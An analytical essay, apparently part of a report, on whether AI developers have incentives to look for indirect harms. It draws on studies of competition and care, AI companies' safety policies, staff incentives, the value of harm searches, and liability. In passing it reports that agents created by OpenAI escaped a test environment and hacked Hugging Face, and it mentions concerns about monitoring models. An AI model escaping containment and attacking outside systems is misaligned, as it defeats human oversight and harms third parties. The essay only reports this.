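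### Rushed work in structural biology

Better evidence that competition itself reduces care comes from scientists racing to publish first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The database scores the quality of each structure, for example by how fine the detail is. Hill and Stein used facts known in advance, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how many citations each structure would attract. They compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Scientists were more likely to race for the more promising structures, and they finished them more than two months faster, with quality about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

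Promising proteins may be harder to work on, which could also lower the quality of their structures. Hill and Stein therefore looked at government-funded groups that aimed to cover a wide range of proteins and cared less about publishing first. Quality also fell with a protein's promise in these groups, but less steeply. The difference between these groups and other scientists suggests that competition made scientists finish promising structures over four months faster and lowered the structures' quality by about 0.4 standard deviations. These may be underestimates, because the government-funded groups may also have felt some pressure to be first.

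Hill and Stein also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine they had some early results. They told some that a rival was probably working on a very similar project and others that this was unlikely. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17. Those expecting a rival also planned slightly fewer checks, which lowered an index of quality by 3.4 per cent. Hill and Stein assigned the scenarios at random, so expecting a rival caused these differences, at least in what the scientists said they would do. Only about a tenth of those invited responded, but a larger survey found similar effects in most of the other fields it covered.

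Some of the cost fell on other scientists. Improving a rushed structure usually means repeating the whole experiment, and Hill and Stein estimate that researchers have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on such repairs since 1971. This is still very different from indirect harm, because the database scores every structure, so other scientists can see which ones are poor and redo them, while nobody keeps a similar score of how a product affects people who never use it.

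### Lenient car inspections

Vehicle emissions tests are a closer match to the problem of harm to outsiders, because the driver wants to pass and everyone else breathes the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 private stations in New York State. The state set the price, so stations could not compete by charging less. A station's pass rate was about 0.07 percentage points higher for each additional rival within 0.2 miles. As 7 per cent of cars failed, this means that roughly one in 100 cars that should have failed passed instead, per rival.

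Two further results suggest that the cause was competition for customers, rather than healthier cars or more skilled mechanics in busy areas. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. The effect was larger for cars from 2000 or earlier, whose test results were easier to fake, and close to zero for newer ones.

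The effect in Chile was much larger. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses more than 15 million inspections of older cars to compare the same cars and stations before and after a new competitor arrived. The pass rate for smog checks at existing stations rose from 90 per cent to about 95 per cent, so they rejected about half as many polluting cars. Most of the effect came from the first rival to enter a market. Barahona and colleagues argue that this explains the small effect in New York, where most stations already had rivals and were lenient.

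They also found that air pollution rose by about 20 per cent after a competitor arrived. I trust the direction of this result more than its size.

The government allowed new stations mainly where the number of cars was growing, and the extra cars would themselves add to pollution. Pass rates had also begun to rise at least two quarters before a new station opened. Barahona and colleagues think existing stations were building a reputation for easy passes, but something else may already have been raising pass rates.

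Stations also became more lenient on safety checks, but the study found no effect on road accidents. One possible explanation it gives is that drivers learn about bad brakes anyway and repair them or drive more carefully. That would fit Dafoe's suggestion that competition mostly does not reduce the kinds of safety that buyers notice. However, accidents have so many causes that a small increase would be hard to detect.

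Exhaust fumes harm outsiders directly, scientists understand them well, and the government had already told the stations what to measure. A developer checking for indirect harms would first have to work out what to look for.

### Airline finances

Airline passengers, unlike drivers having their cars inspected, have no reason to want leniency. Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) followed 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher was associated with a 7.4 per cent lower accident rate the following year. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record, so it probably isn't just that well-managed airlines are both more profitable and safer. The link seemed strongest among the smaller airlines.

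Rose measured profitability rather than competition, and an airline's profits can fall because of a recession or expensive fuel as well as rivals. The deregulation of 1978, which let airlines compete more freely, is closer to a test of competition. Rose's data show no increase in accident risk after it, though better aircraft may have hidden a small effect.

Later research found a more complicated link between profits and safety. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* describes Madsen's study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Managers close to a financial target may be the most tempted to spend less on safety, much as the executives in Graham and colleagues' survey would give up long-term value to avoid narrowly missing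 a forecast.

Of these cases, airline accidents are the least like indirect harm. They kill customers, the public hears about them, and investigators usually find the cause.

### Anthropic's revised policy

AI companies sometimes say openly that their rivals affect their safety policies. Anthropic's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy required stronger protections for more capable models, and the company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put them in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

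Anthropic (2026) described the revision as a way to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent. It also cited competition. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could end up less safe (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Anthropic added that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

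Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pause with a safety roadmap, published risk reports and external review. It also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic's argument is strongest when rivals are close behind and less careful. If Anthropic were a year ahead, a pause of a few months would not let any rival overtake it. A company that wanted to drop an expensive promise for other reasons could also make this argument, so it is only moderate evidence that competition caused the change. Dropping a promise to pause also doesn't prove that a company takes less care, and Anthropic did delay training its next model later in the year.

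The policy covers catastrophic risks. Even the original version would not have required Anthropic to pause if its models were putting people out of work or making newspapers worse.

### What delayed a release at OpenAI

OpenAI, by contrast, did slow a model because of its risks. In August 2026 it said it was pausing parts of its work on GPT-6 Astra but would eventually release the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cybersecurity.

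Seetharaman reported that agents created by OpenAI escaped from a test environment in the summer and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, although it was the first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Such a model could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI first gave access to a limited set of organisations and reserved the most powerful cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A company with close rivals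 can therefore slow down for a risk it takes seriously, but a two-week pause in some training is a much smaller sacrifice than the open-ended pause that Anthropic once promised.

Risks to users' mental health did help to stop an erotic mode for ChatGPT, which OpenAI postponed indefinitely in March 2026. The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026) reports that advisers had warned of harm to vulnerable users and that the age checks made too many errors. But OpenAI was also changing its commercial priorities, so safety may not have been the deciding reason.

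Both decisions concerned direct risks, hacking in one case and harm to users in the other. Neither was based on concern about lost jobs or damage to the news. Competition is only one possible reason. OpenAI can test a model's hacking abilities before release and limit who may use them, but it can't test how employers will respond. Holding back one model would also save few jobs if rivals sold similar models.

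### How strong the causal evidence is

There is moderately strong evidence that competition can reduce care in ways that lead to direct harm or poor-quality work. The best evidence comes from Hill and Stein's comparisons and from the opening of new inspection stations in Chile. Both settings rewarded carelessness, either with credit for being first or with customers who wanted an easy pass. The airline data suggest that competition may do little damage where customers and regulators both punish accidents. The evidence about AI companies is weaker, because nobody can observe what Anthropic or OpenAI would have done without rivals.

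There is almost no causal evidence on how competition affects the care companies take over indirect harm. None of these studies measured whether competition makes a company less likely to look for second- or third-order harms, or to act on them. Firms that neglect a well-understood harm to outsiders, like the Chilean stations, may well neglect an obscure one even more. But competition can only reduce care that a company would otherwise have taken. A monopoly that would never have to pay for an indirect harm may have no more reason to look for it than a company with five rivals.

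## Status, credit and careers

Employees compete with one another for promotion and recognition, even at a company with no rivals. The work that earns them credit affects which harms they look for, whatever the company stands to gain or lose.

People who build a new product can put it on their CVs, but people who prevent a harm get no such credit. Suppose an engineer persuades a company not to release the product from the earlier example, which had a 10 per cent chance of causing $2 billion of harm. There is a 90 per cent chance that the product would have been harmless and the engineer's caution only cost the company sales, and a 10 per cent chance that it prevented a disaster. Because the product was never released, neither the engineer nor anyone else will ever learn which.

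Repairing a harm is easier to reward than preventing one, because a team can compare complaints before and after the fix. Staff who want credit therefore have some reason to wait until a problem is visible. Collingridge argued that by then the technology may be expensive to change.

### When a search finds nothing

Looking for a harm can be as thankless as preventing one. Gross and Bergstrom's *Rationalizing risk aversion in science* models a similar problem among academics. Funders often say they want bold research, yet scientists tend to choose safe projects. In the model, other scientists can see what a researcher publishes but not how hard the researcher worked or how risky the project was. If a project produces nothing, they can't tell whether the researcher tried something bold and failed or was lazy.

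Each researcher chooses a level of effort, e, and a level of risk, r, both between 0 and 1. In the paper's main example, the chance of a publishable result is e(1 − r), and the average value of a published result is r. Riskier projects fail more often but are worth more when they succeed. The expected value of the research is therefore:

expected value = e × r × (1 − r)

This is highest, at 0.25, when researchers work as hard as they can and choose a risk of 0.5. If the scientific community could see effort, it could reward everyone who worked hard equally, whatever they found, and nobody would have a reason to choose safer projects. But if it can't see effort, equal rewards would give researchers no reason to work hard. It therefore has to reward publishing more than not publishing, which also penalises researchers whose risky projects fail.

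The community could make up for this by rewarding major discoveries very generously. In the example, this would restore the expected value of research to the full 0.25, but it would leave many hard-working researchers with little or nothing. Because researchers dislike risking their livelihoods, they are better off with more even rewards, under which they take fewer risks and work less hard. The expected value of their research then falls to about 0.203, a loss of 19 per cent. Gross and Bergstrom proved that researchers take too little risk when effort affects only the chance of publication. They expect the same when effort also affects quality, but support this only with a numerical example.

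Suppose an engineer who works hard on a new feature has a 90 per cent chance of finishing it, while a researcher who works hard to find a hidden harm has a 10 per cent chance of finding one. Neither can succeed without working hard, and each will do so only for an average payment of at least $9,000. If their manager can see only results, the engineer will need a bonus of $10,000 for succeeding, and the researcher will need one of $90,000. The average payment is the same, but the researcher gets nothing nine times out of ten. A $90,000 bonus would also tempt researchers to exaggerate weak findings.

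A search that finds no harms is only weak evidence that the researcher was idle. If a manager is initially 80 per cent sure that an employee works hard, an unfinished feature should reduce this to 29 per cent, but an empty search should reduce it only to 78 per cent. The search therefore gives the manager little evidence of whether the researcher worked hard, while an engineer can usually point to a finished feature.

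The analogy between academic science and companies is limited. Gross and Bergstrom exclude very large projects, where colleagues can see who is working, and a company's managers can also inspect a researcher's methods, data and notes. When effort is visible, the distortion in the model disappears, even if nobody can see how risky the project was. The model also treats a failed project as worthless, whereas a careful search that finds no harm is useful evidence that harm is less likely. Scientists generally want their colleagues to make discoveries, but a company may not want anyone to discover that its product is harmful, so a manager who can see that a researcher has worked hard may still prefer to promote somebody else.

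Under Registered Reports, a journal reviews a study's design and agrees to publish the results whatever they are. This remedy could be adapted fairly well to companies, which could approve a search for harm in advance and give staff credit for doing it properly. But Gross and Bergstrom warn that researchers may struggle to get approval for studies based on unconventional ideas. Searches for obscure indirect harms might have the same difficulty.

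### What wins support inside companies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of "responsible AI" work, which includes testing systems for unfairness, making their decisions easier to explain, protecting privacy and recording how teams built them. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies often gave this work a lower priority than other AI development.

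Staff described teams with too few people and too little time, often because product teams set the schedule. Managers resisted responsible AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch. Some people avoided the work because other jobs came with more resources. Those who stayed often took on duties outside their formal roles, which contributed to burnout. Start-ups seemed to find it especially hard to make room for responsible AI. One early study in the review found that organisations told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases.

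Staff also told researchers what helped to win support:

- tools that made the work quicker and fitted into existing routines
- arguments about long-term profit and reputation
- requests from customers
- laws, including ones that had not yet taken effect

A drawback of appealing to profit is that companies may adopt ethical practices mainly for publicity, or only where they suit the business, as several studies found. Customers' requests are unlikely to reduce indirect harm much. Law seems more promising, because managers have to take it seriously whether or not buyers care.

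Conditions have improved in some ways. Before about 2022, fairness testing often depended on individual enthusiasts, who sometimes discovered biases by chance. Later studies describe specialist jobs and regular procedures for this testing, and a few companies now count good documentation towards some employees' performance targets. Such targets give staff credit for work that might otherwise go unnoticed, but may also encourage them to write documents that nobody uses.

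Much of this evidence is what people told interviewers. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. People who specialise in responsible AI may sincerely believe it deserves more money, but people in most departments think the same about their own work. The figure of more than 120 is the number of studies in which the complaint came up, and it does not show the share of companies where the complaint is true. The review gives inconsistent figures for how many participants were American, but only nine studies included anyone from Asia. Few studies looked specifically at generative AI, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside leading laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

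Still, similar complaints from so many workplaces over six years are good evidence that many staff expect this work to hold back their careers, which is enough to deter some of them from doing it. The complaints are weaker evidence of how much harm companies miss as a result.

### Impact statements at conferences

Academic conferences can also change what researchers get credit for. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required authors to discuss the wider effects of their work in a "broader impact" statement. The following year it replaced the separate statement with a checklist.

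It is difficult to tell whether the statements changed anyone's research, because the rule applied to every paper submitted that year and left no comparison group. Authors also had to provide the statement at submission, when they had usually finished the research. Writing a few paragraphs on possible harms might influence their next project, but they would get little extra credit for investigating those harms properly. Deng and colleagues describe a similar problem in companies, where staff short of time often treat documentation as a formality.

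### The cost of dissent

Staff who do find a problem may have to disagree openly with the people who decide their pay. In May 2024 Vox reported that even staff leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and would remove the provision that allowed it.

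Such a rule could discourage people from speaking out. Suppose an employee has shares worth $2 million and thinks speaking out carries a 5 per cent risk of losing them. The expected loss is $100,000, but if the warning prevents an indirect harm, nearly all the benefit goes to strangers.

Several people left OpenAI in 2024 complaining about its priorities. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its research on controlling very advanced AI, said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Axios, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence. In June, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked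 AI companies not to retaliate against people who disclosed risks after other channels had failed (Axios, *OpenAI insiders' call*, 2024).

In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma, who had led a team researching safeguards at Anthropic, resigned with an open letter warning that the world was in peril. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same month and wrote an essay for the New York Times criticising the company's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

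The most serious recent dispute began in the autumn, when OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

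They published a joint letter on 8 October, a week after the dismissals became public. In it they denied leaking concerns about how well OpenAI could monitor its Astra model, and denied doing anything improper in their dealings with METR. Each also gave a separate account:

| | Explanation given in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Korbak | OpenAI said the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, but "talking to METR was my job" |
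| Wang | OpenAI said Wang had read an executive's email. Wang said the company had granted the access for recruiting and had not removed it when asked |
| Balesni | The three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests |

According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI replied the next day that it had found a "breach of trust" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said the breach went beyond what the three had disclosed, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also praised "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas", according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). But it did not say exactly what they had done.

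Without those details, outsiders can't tell who is right. Korbak's job may have included talking to METR, and Korbak may still have shared something that OpenAI had not agreed to share. Companies have good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal. But safety staff often need to handle sensitive material and talk to outsiders, so a company that wanted to remove an employee it found troublesome might easily find a rule that person had broken.

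The dismissals could discourage other staff from talking openly to outside evaluators, whichever account is true. Employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't be sure how to avoid doing it themselves, so the safest course is to say less. The three former employees say that people at OpenAI are already afraid to speak, but they have an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody has measured this fear.

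Their letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR. That has not happened. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four organisations that would assess its safety work from inside the company. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

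### Which warnings bring prestige

Working on safety, or criticising an AI company, can also make someone famous. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after three years, 100 million people saw Coxon's posts warning about AI, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Few people who launch a product get that much attention. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported that a senior colleague publicly agreed with Coxon. American lawmakers responded by calling for new rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026).

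Safety expertise also helps researchers find jobs, both at AI laboratories and at independent evaluators. Tom Cunningham, for example, joined the evaluator METR after leaving OpenAI during the dispute over its economic research. A researcher may even gain more recognition in the small field of safety than as one of thousands making models more capable. Safety work therefore no longer necessarily damages a career, at least at the leading AI companies.

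This prestige seems to go mainly to technical work and dramatic dangers. Coxon warned that AI might escape human control, and the three people OpenAI dismissed were concerned with monitoring advanced models. The outside organisations OpenAI chose in November will examine its models' alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developers intend), its safeguards and its monitoring systems. OpenAI's summary of the programme doesn't mention jobs or the quality of news.

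Technical work is also easier to credit. A researcher who makes a model harder to misuse can publish a method and a test score within months. Someone who studies how AI changes newspapers may need years to produce an uncertain estimate, and other researchers may reasonably dispute how much of the change AI caused. Deng and colleagues found that companies particularly lacked responsible AI staff in design, policy and work with users, and that these roles often had little job security. People in these roles seem more likely than model engineers to notice how people and institutions respond to a product.

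There are exceptions, such as Haugen, who became famous for disclosing research on teenagers' body image, and Hitzig, whose essay about advertising appeared in a national newspaper. But both drew attention by leaving and criticising their employers, and few researchers can build a career that way. A leak about teenagers is also easier to report than a gradual change in the labour market.

Privacy is a more encouraging exception. Its harms are often slow and undramatic, but Deng and colleagues' review includes four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities, and privacy came first in all of them. They attribute this largely to privacy laws, which suggests that rules can give a dull subject a status inside companies that it would be unlikely to get through publicity.

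## How much searching for distant harms is worthwhile

Developers could have weak incentives to look for indirect harms without anyone losing much by it. If the harms are small, or no study could find them, a company that doesn't look is just saving money. The case for more searching needs four claims to hold together:

- indirect harms are large enough to matter
- searching finds some of them in time
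- somebody can and will act on the findings
- developers gain less from searching than society does

The claim about developers' gains has the best support. In the earlier example, a danger had an expected cost of $158 million to society but only $3.9 million to the firm. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds a related problem in a model where firms that don't bear all the damage adopt a new technology inefficiently. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) adds that the scientists and laboratories best placed to learn about harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop a technology, so they have little reason to report honestly. But a study can be worth far more to society than to the firm and still not be worth its price. Whether it is worth its price depends on the other claims, which are less secure.

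### Real harms and false alarms

Nobody has a good estimate of how much indirect harm technologies do, but there is better evidence on whether warnings of harm tend to be right. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (Hansen and Tickner, European Environment Agency, 2013) examined 88 health and environmental warnings that critics had dismissed as false alarms. About a third concerned real risks, such as acid rain, and in another third the science was still unsettled. Only four were what Hansen and Tickner call regulatory false positives: swine flu in the United States in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a crop disease called Southern leaf corn blight. The harm from these false positives was mainly economic, though the response to swine flu also caused some deaths.

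Their definition of a false alarm requires that regulators acted on the warning and that later evidence gives at least 67 per cent confidence that the risk wasn't real. This excludes scares that did damage without leading to regulation, such as the supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Anyone deciding whether to pay for more searching should count those as false alarms too.

Most of the 88 cases also concerned physical hazards, and forecasts of social effects are probably less reliable. In 2023, prominent people called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, judge that the call now looks premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They wrote this before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer, and three years is a short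 time for an indirect harm to appear. Still, a pause in 2023 would have delayed much of what people have since learned about AI's risks.

### Trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that societies become safer mainly by making mistakes and correcting them. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that "without error there is no learning" (Wildavsky, 1979). The first models of a new technology are rarely reliable, and if fewer people try them, more of their faults go uncorrected. He also quoted the economist Herbert Simon, who thought that trying to anticipate experience through research was costly and "frequently much less reliable" than learning from it.

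This argument is stronger than it may seem when the harms are indirect. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024; not the Gan who modelled the AI race) points out that laboratory studies may find only a technology's direct effects, not what happens once everyone has adjusted to it. A study might show that AI demotivates students by making their work harder to assess, but miss the personalised teaching that develops later. Research before release can therefore exaggerate a harm as well as overlook one.

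Gans models a choice over two periods. Suppose full use of a technology brings $1 billion of benefits in each period, but would do $3 billion of damage in each if it turned out to be harmful. Benefits and damage in the second period count for 90 per cent as much as in the first. If society could learn nothing from using the technology, it should adopt it only if the chance of harm were below a third. If one period of full use would reveal any harm, and society could then stop, it should try the technology as long as that chance were below 49 per cent. (The January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in this formula that would put the limit at 90 per cent, but its own payoffs give 49.)

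The result changes if the harm can go unnoticed. At a 40 per cent chance of harm, the trial is then worthwhile only if use has more than about a 53 per cent chance of revealing the harm. The result also changes if society can't reverse first-period use. In that case, society should go straight to full use only if the chance of harm is below 21 per cent. If that chance is 30 per cent, it would do best to start at about 59 per cent of full scale and expand only if no harm appeared.

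Trial and error therefore works only when people can survive, notice and reverse the errors. Wildavsky accepted at least part of this. *The Prophylactic Presidency* (Wildavsky and Weiner, 1978) said that where the slightest error could cause catastrophe, people would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". The 1979 letter proposed guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and dealing with the rest as they appeared.

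Most indirect harms are probably survivable. A country can recover from a decade of bad newspapers, for example. But people may never notice what made the newspapers worse, or may notice only after readers and advertisers have left. Wildavsky's argument for correcting harms as they appear therefore works much better for a faulty appliance than for indirect harms like this one.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose a compromise they call an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company can scale up a technology in each period. The regulator adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. Wider use of a technology reveals some of its side effects, but others appear only with time, however many people use it. In their model, this cap gives society the best guaranteed result when the regulator can't tell what the company is learning or how willing it is to take risks. They leave open where to set the limit and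 who should enforce it.

### Leaving an entrenched technology

Finding a harm achieves little if removing it is too expensive. The Collingridge dilemma suggests that removing a harm gets harder as a technology spreads, though much more so for some technologies than for others. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) gives examples of both. Governments moved industry away from ozone-depleting refrigerants and leaded petrol, although the alternatives were more expensive at the time. Regulation encouraged research that made the alternatives more practical. By contrast, people have known since at least the 1950s that petrol cars pollute more than electric ones, but have only recently begun to switch in large numbers.

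Nuclear reactors show how a technology can become entrenched. Heavy-water reactors were probably safer than light-water ones and initially cheaper to run. But nuclear submarines used the light-water design, so private companies invested in it for power stations, and it improved while other designs fell behind. By the time safety became a serious public concern, the alternatives were decades less developed. Switching may therefore be expensive even if few customers object, because no good alternative is ready.

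Governments can prepare for harms without predicting them. They can pay for research on less popular designs, as Gans suggests for AI, so that a replacement is available if the leading design proves harmful. Wildavsky wanted a variety of energy sources for much the same reason.

Sometimes the better response is to improve the harmful technology. In Gans's model, each successful round of research adds a fixed amount to a technology's value. Suppose each round adds $10 billion and the technology does $15 billion of harm. Using it produces a net loss of $5 billion after one round, but a net gain of $5 billion after two. If the harm were $25 billion, two rounds would not be enough, and a ban would make more sense. This "doubling down" works only if the harm stays the same as the technology improves. A social media feed that gets better at holding attention, for example, may also do more damage.

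The examples of reactors and cars support searching early for harms better than the formal model does. Firms in the model can change technology freely in each period, so the model doesn't measure how much society saves by finding a harm before a technology becomes entrenched.

### What a study is worth to society

A simple formula can show how these claims combine:

value of a study = p × q × a × (H − F) − c

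Here p is the chance that the harm is real, q is the chance that the study detects a real harm, and a is the chance that someone acts on the finding. H is the harm that acting would prevent, F is the cost of the fix, and c is the cost of the study. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of $2 billion of harm in today's money, the fix costs $400 million, and the study costs $5 million. The table gives the study's net value to society in millions of dollars.

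| Chance that the study detects the harm | 5% chance of action | 25% chance of action | 75% chance of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −4.6 | −3 | 1 |
| 20% | −3.4 | 3 | 19 |
| 50% | −1 | 15 | 55 |

If there is only a 5 per cent chance that anyone will act, even the best of these studies isn't worth its price. The study breaks even when the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of action is about 3 per cent. This threshold is low because the harm in the example is 400 times the cost of the study, but a search for an obscure harm that no company or regulator could remove might still fall below it.

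False alarms make a study less valuable. Suppose the study also wrongly reports harm for 10 per cent of harmless products, and people are as likely to pay for the fix after a false report as after a true one. With a 75 per cent chance of action, the study that detects half of real harms is worth $28 million instead of $55 million, and the study that detects a fifth of them loses $8 million. When the weaker study reports harm, the chance that the harm is real is only 18 per cent, so the fix costs more than the damage it would be expected to prevent. It would be more sensible to run a second study before paying for the fix.

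The value of a study also depends on when it is done. Suppose a study has a 20 per cent chance of detecting the harm before release and a 60 per cent chance after five years of use, with a 50 per cent chance of action either way. Setting aside false alarms and the cost of the study, the early study is worth $16 million. If the technology has become entrenched and the fix now costs $1.6 billion, the later study is worth only $12 million, although it is three times as likely to find the harm. If the fix costs only $800 million, the later study is worth $36 million, and waiting is better unless the product does a lot of damage in the meantime. Early searching is therefore most useful for technologies that become hard to replace, as light-water reactors did, and less urgent where a replacement will be easy to find.

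### The costs of caution

Searching for harms may not delay a product if the study runs alongside the release, but a finding of harm, or a rule that requires a study first, often causes delay. The people who lose from a delay are as hard to identify as the victims of indirect harm. A patient, for example, may never learn that a cancelled project would have led to a cure. Gans cites research which found that patents on medical implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability.

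Precaution can also cause indirect harms. Wildavsky argued that banning slightly toxic chemicals with a long record of use could lead people to replace them with chemicals they knew much less about, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *Aaron Wildavsky*. The hydrofluorocarbons that replaced ozone-depleting refrigerants, for example, are powerful greenhouse gases.

Delay may still be worthwhile when people need time to adjust. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) compares instant adoption of AI with slower adoption, which gives up some gains but reduces the costs of adjustment. Suppose slower adoption would save $3 billion in these costs but give up the equivalent of half a year's full benefits. It would then be better only if the technology's full benefits were less than $6 billion a year.

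Officials who decide whether to approve a technology may be too cautious, because their incentives are the opposite of developers'. People injured by a drug can blame the regulator that approved it, while people who would have benefited from a rejected drug seldom know who they are. Trials for American drug approval normally allow a 2.5 per cent chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) weighed the side effects of useless drugs against the damage done by each disease, and calculated that the best threshold would be 27.9 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 16.6 per cent for cirrhosis of the liver.

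For prostate cancer, however, it would be only 1.2 per cent, so the usual standard is too lenient. Fear of blame doesn't easily explain that leniency. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that medicine took the standard from other industries, particularly manufacturing, so habit may matter as much as fear. The study is good evidence that one rule suits different diseases badly, but weak evidence about officials' motives. Officials can also be too lenient, especially when a powerful industry is pressing them for approval.

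### Competition for attention

Time spent on distant harms can take attention away from present ones. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this objection in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but object to calculations that multiply a small chance of human extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people, because the result outweighs any present harm even though the probability is only somebody's opinion. They argue that such reasoning diverts money and attention from holding companies accountable today, and cite $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy has directed to AI alignment research.

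That figure shows that one kind of research has a rich supporter, but it doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. The objection to false precision is stronger, and it also applies to the formula above. If nobody knows whether the chance of harm is 10 per cent or 0.1 per cent, the study could be worth millions or almost nothing. The formula is more useful for finding which assumption matters most than for deciding how much to spend.

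Loi and colleagues mainly criticize speculation about superintelligent AI. They also suspect that people who make these calculations neglect harms with complicated causes, such as rights violations that weaken democracy and leave governments less able to deal with a later catastrophe. This is a reason to search more for indirect harms, as long as the search starts from something people can already observe.

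### When more searching is justified

More searching is easiest to justify under these conditions:

- The harm could be large, and ordinary use would reveal it too late or not at all.
- A study has a realistic chance of finding it, and somebody has both the power and a reason to act.
- Removing the harm will become much more expensive as the technology spreads.
- The study causes little delay, or the delay costs less than the harm it could prevent.

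A company could release a new social media feed in some regions first and let researchers compare local newspapers there with those elsewhere. Researchers could then see how newspapers react to the feed, which they can't learn from a laboratory study. The company would lose some early revenue, and the comparison would miss any effect that appears only once a whole country uses the feed. But publishers would have time to react while the company could still change the feed fairly cheaply.

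## Liability and insurance

The main economic argument for liability is that it gives companies a financial reason to look for harm to outsiders, even if nobody at the company cares about the people harmed. For example, a company that had to pay for any damage its new social media feed did to newspapers would have a better reason to try the feed in a few regions first.

### How negligence and strict liability compare

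In principle, negligence and strict liability lead companies to take the same care. Under strict liability, a company takes any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, because it pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it takes the same precautions because a court would otherwise find it careless. The rules differ more in their effect on how much of a risky activity companies do and how much they try to learn about its risks.

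Suppose a company can launch a service in 20 cities. In each city, it would earn $3 million and cause an expected $6 million of harm to outsiders. A known precaution costs $1 million per city and halves the harm. By spending $15 million on research, the company would find a way to remove the remaining harm for another $500,000 per city.

| | Total profit under negligence | Total profit under strict liability |
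|---|---|---|
| No launch | 0 | 0 |
| Launch with the known precaution only | $40 million | −$20 million |
| Research, then launch with both precautions | $15 million | $15 million |

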